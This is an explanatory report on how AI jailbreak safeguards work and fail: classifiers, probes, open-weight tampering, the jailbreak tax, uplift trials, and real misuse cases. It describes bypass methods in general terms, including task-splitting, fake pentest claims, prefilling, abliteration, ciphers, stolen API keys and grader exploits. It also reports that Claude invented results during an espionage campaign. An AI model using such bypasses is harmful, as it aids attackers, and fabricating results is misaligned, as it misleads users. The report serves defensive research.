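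3. The developer varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
4. The developer adds ordinary requests from contractors, so that the classifier doesn't learn to block everything that mentions a chemical.
5. The developer fine-tunes a language model on the labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, and chooses a score above which the product will block it.

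One classifier reads the user's request. Another reads the answer while the chat model is still writing it, and after each token it estimates the chance that the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. If $p_t$ is the estimate after $t$ tokens, training on a harmful answer of $T$ tokens penalises the classifier by

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t,$$

and on a harmless answer by the same sum with $1-p_t$ in place of $p_t$. The classifier therefore learns to recognise a harmful answer early, and the product can cut it off before the user has read much of it.

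Unlike a chat model, a classifier doesn't have to be helpful, so an attacker can't exploit a conflict between following instructions and refusing. The developer can also cover a new threat by rewriting the classifier's rules and generating new examples, without retraining the chat model. But a classifier learns from examples, so it may miss a request disguised in a way that none of them cover.

### What the first classifiers achieved

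Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

None of the 113 submitted reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to an unprotected model's, no report covered more than five questions. Many of the better results exploited the grader, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that scored points through length alone. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

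The prototype achieved this with a refusal rate far too high for a real product. It would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to guard against chemical weapons requests, using a smaller model for the classifiers and a longer list of permitted content. They tested it with automatically generated attacks, after discarding any that failed on a model without safety training. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's trained refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the system needed 23.7% more computation.

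The public then had a week to attack a version of this system. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because a grader told participants when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers or investigate people who kept triggering them. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants or teams did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

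### Later versions

One of the original classifiers checked only requests and the other only answers, so neither checked the two together. An attacker could exploit this by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by getting the model to answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the request.

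This classifier cost 50% more to run, so they put a cheaper one in front of it. The cheaper one screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges, about 10% of traffic, to the expensive one. It can raise false alarms fairly often because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

The final version uses something cheaper still, a linear probe. At every token, the probe multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds them up to produce a score for harm. With $\psi_t$ for the activations at token $t$, the estimated probability is

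$$\sigma(w^\top\psi_t+b),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In practice the system averages the scores over recent tokens, so that one odd word doesn't stop a harmless answer. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe costs almost nothing. Anthropic had found in 2025 that a detector built on the model's own computations could slightly outperform a separate classifier that added about 25% to the computing cost, though only on fixed test sets.

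The table compares the systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | High-risk jailbreaks found per million test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
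| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the most impressive result. The evidence that the final version is harder to jailbreak is weaker. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in about 198,000 queries. The rate for separate classifiers would predict 3.7, but even at that rate there was about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs taken together. Testers found eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the same rate, although the questions and rewards changed between tests.

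Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 paper, which came from a small sample and a different set of classifiers. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues report for separate classifiers, the drop is about a third.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in 1,736 hours of testing. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

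### Why one flag means little and many mean more

Because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks may be harmless, even if it refuses only 0.05% of traffic. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attack, and the filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.05% of everything else. In ten million queries, it would block 95 attacks and about 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

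These mistakes are more common in some subjects than in others. Sharma and colleagues found that over-refusal rose more for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general. Cybersecurity is even harder to filter, because defenders need much of the help that attackers want. When Anthropic tightened Fable 5's filter to block one reported technique, the filter also began blocking routine coding requests more often. A developer that keeps making its filter stricter will eventually lose customers.

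Several flags on one account are more informative than a single flag. At a false-flag rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 2,000 harmless queries a month can expect one flag. If the flags are independent, the chance of getting ten or more is about one in nine million. Real flags aren't independent, since a toxicologist might ask about poisons all day, so a developer would need to look at the account before banning anyone. But it could review a few accounts much more closely than it could review every query.

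The UK AISI has reported an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers but generates very many flagged queries. A defence that evaluates each exchange separately takes no further action after a flag, so the attacker can keep learning from flagged queries. A system that counts flags across the whole account could stop the attack before it succeeds.

Account-level monitoring has gaps too. An attacker can divide the search for a jailbreak among many accounts, and a business that builds on a model may send thousands of people's queries through a single account. Monitoring is also better at catching the search than the later use of a jailbreak, because a different person can use a working jailbreak from a new account and trigger few or no flags.

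### How much a second safeguard adds

Stacking imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must defeat all of them is called defence in depth. Suppose 20% of attacks get past a model's refusals and 2% get past its filter. If the failures are independent, the share that gets past both is

$$0.20\times0.02=0.004,$$

or 0.4%. If every attack that fools the filter also gets past the refusals, the share is 2%, and the refusals add nothing to the filter. It can't be higher than 2%, because an attack has to get past the filter to succeed.

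Even a weak tendency to fail together makes a large difference. If the failure rates are $a$ and $b$ and the correlation between failures is $\rho$, the share of attacks that defeats both safeguards is

$$ab+\rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

With the same numbers, a correlation of 0.1 raises the result from 0.4% to 0.96%. The result reaches its 2% maximum at a correlation of only about 0.29.

The more layers a defense has, the more its reliability depends on whether they fail independently. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together in one case in ten billion if the failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they were perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods for aligning AI systems, and they tentatively conclude that many of these methods share ways of failing.

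The failures of refusals and filters are probably somewhat correlated. The prototype's classifiers were fine-tuned copies of the model they protected, so a disguise that was unfamiliar to one might well be unfamiliar to the other. Attackers who know about both safeguards will also look for attacks that defeat both, and it is hard to estimate how many of those exist from average failure rates.

Developers can choose safeguards that fail on different attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the probe needed far less compute. They did not compare the probe with Claude's trained refusals. Since the probe reads the activations of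 the same model that produces the refusals, those two might share more weaknesses than the probe and an external classifier do.

### When the user controls the model

When a developer releases a model's weights, most of its defence in depth is lost. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai said it had protected its GLM-5.3 model by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals come with the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring, and Z.ai can't ban them because they have no account.

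*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated cyberattack tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Because their test compares a model without added protections to a protected product, it doesn't show that Anthropic trains better refusals. The comparison is still relevant to the risk of misuse, because an attacker can choose which of the two to use. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, had already found that the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, allowed help with developing cyber exploits.

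Someone who has downloaded a model doesn't need a jailbreak, because retraining can remove the refusals permanently. This used to take time and expertise, but WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that it had become much easier in recent months. People who can't do it themselves can download a model that someone else has altered. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the model-sharing site hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labeled as having their guardrails removed.

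### Refusals that resist removal

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train refusals that survive this kind of tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried up to 40 settings for each attack on each model, as a determined attacker would, and used StrongREJECT to score the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. They counted only results where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker.

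At least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.74 on every model. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a user can do this by accident. Most of the models had up to 8 billion parameters, but two with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to alter.

A defence called TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the protected model's score on the general test had fallen from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone attacked it. Some defences did better when Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help a company that lets customers retrain a model on its own servers, where it can limit the training. It doesn't help once the weights can be downloaded, because anyone who has them can train for as long as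 they like.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that two simpler methods still defeat recent defences against fine-tuning. In prefilling, the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. In abliteration, the attacker suppresses the internal signal linked to refusal. Including abliteration in the safety training made both abliteration and fine-tuning less successful, but the researchers caution that a defence remains vulnerable if it leaves the harmful knowledge in the model.

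Removing the knowledge has worked better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered dangerous biological material out of the pretraining data. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, and fine-tuning on ordinary text didn't restore the missing knowledge. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found the best defences withstood only several hundred steps when outsiders tested them. Adding other safeguards strengthened the filtered models further.

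A model trained on filtered data can't give a good answer because it never learned one, so there is no refusal for an attacker to remove. But an attacker who has the missing documents can put them in the prompt or train the model further on them. Filtering also seems less suited to cybersecurity, as Moonshot's limited success with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests.

### Unreliable, or never meant to work alone

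Critics of safety fine-tuning can point out that trained refusals stopped only 14% of the automated attacks in Anthropic's own test, and that TamperBench found no open-weight model whose refusals survived tampering. They could conclude that developers have spent years on a method that fails whenever someone tries hard enough to defeat it.

Developers can reply that they never meant refusals to work alone. Sharma and colleagues describe their classifiers as layers in a "swiss-cheese" model, where each layer has holes and safety depends on the holes not lining up. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also adopted defence in depth. Refusals still help in such a system by blocking casual misuse and forcing serious attackers to make attempts that monitoring can detect.

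The reply is fair for a hosted product, but only on subjects where the product has other safeguards. The services for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, blocked none of FAR.AI's technical cyber requests in advance, so much more depended on the models' refusals. A developer that relies on defence in depth also needs evidence of how often its safeguards fail together, which separate success rates for the refusals and the filter can't provide.

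For open-weight models, the critics are right, and some developers concede the main point. When testers removed the safeguards from models by Google and Meta, Google called this an "already known technical challenge" for open models, according to Digital Today. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible at biology and cyberattacks. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level for biological risk. OpenAI therefore based its argument for releasing the weights on what the model couldn't do even without its refusals.

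## How much a jailbroken model helps an attacker

OpenAI asked how much gpt-oss could help an attacker if its refusals were removed, and the same question applies to any jailbreak. If the attacker could get equally good help from a textbook or another model, the jailbreak has defeated a safeguard without making the attacker more dangerous.

### The choice of baseline

Capability gain, also called uplift, is what an attacker can do with the jailbroken model beyond what other available tools allow. For a particular attacker and goal, one way to write it is

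$$G = P(\text{success}\mid\text{other tools and the jailbroken model}) - P(\text{success}\mid\text{other tools}).$$

How much a jailbroken model helps an attacker depends on what other tools the attacker has, such as search engines, textbooks, weaker models that answer without a jailbreak, and open-weight models that someone has already modified to stop refusing. It also depends on what the attacker already knows. A trained virologist may learn nothing from an answer that would help a novice a great deal.

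An attacker's gain from a jailbreak is measured against what they could do with every other available tool, so it can disappear when a better tool is released, even if the jailbroken model hasn't changed. Suppose a jailbreak of a closed model let an attacker solve 80% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws. When the best alternative was Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%, the jailbreak would have added about 47 percentage points. It would have added nothing once anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solves 81% and has refusals that are easy to get past.

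Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of how people have misused its Claude models, defines uplift as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. By that measure, help from Claude counts as uplift even if a free model would have done just as well. This definition is reasonable for judging whether AI as a whole makes attackers more dangerous, but judging how much one product's safeguards matter requires a comparison with the other models an attacker could use.

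### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, for example when an attacker hides a question in a cipher or a story and so gives the model more to work through. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named this loss of quality and defined it precisely.

Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes an expert, so researchers tested jailbroken models on questions with known answers. They made models refuse harmless subjects, such as school mathematics, then jailbroke them and compared their accuracy with that of the original models. Some models refused because of an instruction in the system prompt, and others because of fine-tuning. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers reworded arithmetic problems to be about things like bombs, which triggered the model's real safety training. They also reworded the same problems to be about things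 like unicorns and kept only the problems the model could still solve in that form, so that strange wording alone wouldn't explain a wrong answer.

If the original model answers a share $B$ of the questions correctly, and the jailbroken model gets a share $J$ right among those it doesn't refuse, the tax is

$$\frac{B-J}{B}.$$

A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% when jailbroken has lost a third of its accuracy. The jailbreak tax measures this loss counting only the questions the model answers, so a jailbreak that rarely gets past refusals can still have a low tax.

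Across eight attacks, the jailbreak tax, meaning the share of a model's accuracy lost when it is jailbroken, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Long prompts full of compliant examples reduced accuracy very little. The largest losses came from attacks that used a second model to keep rewriting the request until the first one complied. Attacks that were equally good at overcoming refusals often reduced accuracy by very different amounts.

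The best attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so making the models refuse had done little damage to their abilities. But a jailbreak that preserves accuracy doesn't necessarily give an attacker much new capability. Nikolić and colleagues measured whether a jailbreak restores what the model could do before, and they note that an internet search might provide the same harmful help.

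### Why stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the measurement on newer models with 28 jailbreaks. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked real products. Nineteen disguised the text with ciphers, and the rest used techniques such as role-play and text found by automated search.

The researchers tested five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer, some of which told the model to reason first or check its work. They kept the best result for each jailbreak and set of questions, much as a determined attacker would.

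The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, or 20.4 percentage points. Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, or 7.1 points. Much of the difference came from the ciphers, some of which Haiku couldn't decode but a stronger model could. In transcripts from three of the models, decoding success correlated closely with answering correctly ($r = 0.79$). Typical jailbreaks without a cipher reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model except Haiku.

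An attacker often has to choose between a weaker model that answers freely and a stronger one that needs a jailbreak. At maximum effort, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on all five sets of questions than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. A model can therefore be more useful to an attacker than its predecessor was, even after the jailbreak reduces its performance.

Jailbreaks lowered scores more on questions that required reasoning than on questions that required recall. Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond and by 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests knowledge. Without a jailbreak, letting the models reason before answering raised their scores by 25 points on GPQA Diamond and by 1 point on WMDP Bio. Zhu and colleagues treat the link with reasoning as suggestive, because there were only five sets of questions, and the sets also differed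 in other ways. Longer jailbreaks also tended to lower scores more.

The average accuracy loss across 28 jailbreaks can mislead, because Anthropic's current classifiers stop most of them and an attacker cares about the loss from those that get through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got 92 to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past the classifiers, depending on the model, and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost only 2% of its accuracy. The method puts text found by automated search before the question and leaves the question unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode. One elaborate number cipher got 52 to 92% of the prompts through, but the models lost about a third of their accuracy.

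The researchers also checked whether attacks that fool the classifier more thoroughly also make the model's answers worse, a trade-off that would help defenders. They found no such trade-off for Boundary Point Jailbreaking. They conclude that a safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

That advice seems right for question answering, but the evidence is narrower than the conclusion. All the models came from one developer, and the questions were harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. Multiple-choice scores also understate severe losses, since a model guessing at random would still get a quarter of four-option questions right.

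The jailbreak tax may be much larger on long tasks. In a preliminary test, some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals by an average of 40% on an agentic task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that small reasoning errors may compound, though they didn't test this. Compounding could produce a loss this large. If a jailbreak made every step 7.7% less likely to succeed, and a single failure ruined the task, six or seven steps would be enough to lose about 40%.

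### A trial in a real laboratory

A model's test scores don't measure what a person can do with its answers, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

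The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models help a user who doesn't have to get past those filters.

The main question was whether participants could complete three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant ($P = 0.759$).

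AI could still have made completion much less likely or more than twice as likely, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few participants succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

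Other measurements suggested a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others ($P = 0.059$). For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the stage. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that combined the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

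Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and those who had AI became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text does, and that novices may not recognise a wrong answer.

Wrong answers seem to have mattered a great deal. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with other researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, to reexamine the participants' conversations and notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials for the DNA task, but only 12 of them completed it, which looked like a failure of manual skill.

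But many of the 56 had requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been 41% instead of 21%. Choosing materials was a purely computational problem, the kind a better model can solve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial might well find a larger gain.

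The trial shows even less about experts. A trained biologist could get more out of the same model by spotting bad answers and asking better questions, but may also need less help. The trial also didn't cover everything a real attacker would have to do, since the laboratory came fully equipped and participants didn't have to combine their results into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate of the risk from the most advanced models.

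### An espionage campaign run through Claude

There is also evidence from real attacks, most of it from the companies whose models the attackers used. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

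The attackers bypassed Claude's trained refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and by using software to split each attack into small technical tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its length and intensity, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It then spent ten days investigating and banning accounts.

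Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. But the tools were mostly standard open-source programs, and Claude sometimes exaggerated or invented results, such as reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

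The 80 to 90% figure is a share of the labour, not a measure of added capability. A government that already employs hackers might have assigned more people or used another model. The attackers almost certainly gained speed and scale, but nobody knows how many of the break-ins they would have achieved without this model.

### Old methods with less labour

A month before Anthropic described the campaign, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported no evidence that the company's own models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. One case was a group whose phishing (the use of deceptive messages to steal information) served Chinese intelligence interests and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry. In WPTV's *Evolution, not revolution*, Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering, described the pattern across all the cases as "incremental efficiency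 gains, not new capabilities" and said the models had refused clearly malicious requests.

The two companies disagree less about the facts than about their importance. Anthropic also found familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment, in the cyberattacks it investigated up to August 2026, but it argues that AI has changed the cost of using them. Cheaper labour makes an attacker more capable if the attacker couldn't otherwise have done the work.

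A French-speaking activist, working alone in the spring of 2026, used Claude to attack 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine, filled with tens of millions of stolen records, for looking up a political movement's supporters by name. One person probably could not have done all this so quickly without AI, although another model might have worked just as well.

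The hacktivist used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model. Stolen keys defeat account-level safeguards without any jailbreak, because the requests seem to come from a legitimate customer. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters also used stolen API keys. In one of their attacks, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying access credentials from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

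Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 and found that 67.3% had used AI to write attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). These are only the accounts Anthropic caught, so the percentage may not describe attackers in general.

### When nobody needed a jailbreak

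In many recorded cases the safeguards worked, or the attacker never had to defeat them. The table gives examples from Anthropic's 2026 review.

| Case | What happened to the safeguards | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of spyware | Partly bypassed: Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the user split up the work | Wrote and tested surveillance tools |
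| Missile engineers in Yemen | Partly bypassed: they blocked many requests, but others got through with the purpose hidden | Replaced human software engineers; a test rocket apparently failed |
| Fake dating apps | Never triggered: no single conversation revealed the fraud | Ran 4,700 personas that talked to at least 25,000 people |
| Surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Absent from the finished system, which runs on local models | Did most of the engineering |
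| Bird flu research | Held on the stronger models, so the researcher used the weakest ones | Mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis |
| Toxin research, two projects | Never triggered, by design | Helped with computational design that has both medical and harmful uses |

Anthropic banned the biologists mainly for evading its prohibition on use from their countries, and doesn't allege that any of them intended harm. It published the cases because the same research could help someone make a weapon. Its classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known biological weapons, so they didn't block the toxin projects. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was about weakening a virus, though some of the same knowledge could help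 someone strengthen one.

Blocking a request can also send it to another model. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. The request came through a platform used by dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developers responded by sending the questions Claude wouldn't answer to a competitor's model. The classifier worked as intended, but how much protection it provided depends on how capable the other model was.

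OpenAI has seen people combine models too, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

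Sometimes a model's help makes little difference to an attacker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two networks that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons about electricity prices and US tariffs. Most of their requests were ordinary ones that no safeguard should block, but ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. Most of the posts that OpenAI found got little or no response from real people, so ChatGPT made content easier to produce but gained the networks hardly any influence.

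### Gaps in the record

Threat reports have no control group, so they can't show what an attacker would have achieved without the model. They also leave out attackers the company didn't catch and those who run open-weight models themselves. Anthropic chose the cases it reported because they were notable and new, and describes them as not typical. It also has a commercial interest in showing that it catches attackers.

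Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse in Anthropic's 2026 review involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. The stronger safeguards on those models may explain this, but there had also been little opportunity for misuse to occur and for Anthropic to find it. Fable 5 had been out for less than three months when the review period ended, and Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners.

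## The argument from jailbreaks to catastrophic misuse

The misuse of AI models on record consists mostly of espionage, theft, fraud and propaganda, not mass killing. But developers and the government institutes that test their models now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, according to Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. Jailbreaks are part of the reason. The argument from jailbreaks to catastrophe has five premises:

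1. Some deployed models could help a person cause mass harm.
2. Determined people can bypass the safeguards on those models.
3. A bypass gives these people a real advantage over what they could do with other tools.
4. Some of them intend mass harm.
5. The remaining barriers, such as getting materials, practical skill, police work, public health measures and patching, will not stop them all.

If all five are true, deploying the models raises the risk of catastrophe.

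Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a full version of this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Mass killing requires motive and ability, and few people have both. Someone able to make a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner that skill. He writes that "all models can be jailbroken", which is why Anthropic added classifiers as a second line of defence.

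The argument requires that someone who wants to cause a catastrophe can also get a working jailbreak. The experts who spend hours inventing a jailbreak for the UK AI Security Institute don't want to kill anyone, and a person who does may not have their skill or patience. But once one person invents a jailbreak and makes it public, anyone can use it.

### What jailbreaks are evidence for

| Premise | Evidence from jailbreaks | Other evidence needed |
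|---|---|---|
| Models have dangerous capabilities | Very little | Tests of models without safeguards, and trials with people |
| Determined people can bypass the safeguards | Strong | How long a bypass of the whole product takes, and for whom |
| A bypass gives a real advantage | Partial: whether the model stays capable when jailbroken | Comparisons with other tools |
| Some of these people intend mass harm | Almost none | Research on terrorism, and police and company records |
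| The remaining barriers won't stop them all | Almost none | Laboratory studies, checks on DNA suppliers, and the history of failed attacks |

OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a 2025 test of laboratory troubleshooting, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that such tests aren't strong evidence that models let amateurs make biological weapons, largely because the tests leave out the physical work and so reveal little either way.

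Biological attacks may be rare mainly because few people intend to commit them. The United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science a year, yet its deadliest modern biological attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen bioattacks in history. That is too few to show whether a lack of knowledge prevents them.

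These numbers are what we would expect if Amodei's argument were correct, even though they may look reassuring. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt a mass-casualty attack in a given year if they had the skill. Then 300,000 trained biologists would make about one attempt every 33 years. If AI gave the same skill to 300 million people, they would make 30 attempts a year. This assumes that anyone with the motive would also do months of difficult work, which is doubtful. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about novices.

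Research on terrorism gives more reason for doubt. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) argues that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for example, made bomb timers from a gadget that reminded motorists when their parking would expire. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Company records show that many people misuse models, but the records are weak evidence that any of these people intend to kill on a large scale. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, for instance, covered only cyber misuse.

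Someone who gets weapons information from a jailbroken model would still face practical barriers to using it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin but released it so ineffectively on the Tokyo subway that it killed 14 people rather than hundreds. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons and, according to Glazzard and colleagues, has yet to demonstrate a serious capability. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed scientists from the former US and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that predictions about new technologies leave out the difficulties their users face.

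Other barriers are weaker than they should be. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. When he wrote, US law didn't require suppliers to screen orders. In September, Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still listed DNA screening among the gaps.

The barriers to catastrophic misuse also depend partly on what models can do. Lack of practical skill has probably stopped more attackers than any law has, and a model that can diagnose a failed experiment could weaken that barrier.

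### How the premises combine into a risk

The conclusion that deployment raises the risk would be true even if the increase were tiny. To estimate its size, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, turn the premises into quantities. They consider novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The expected damage per year is

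$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

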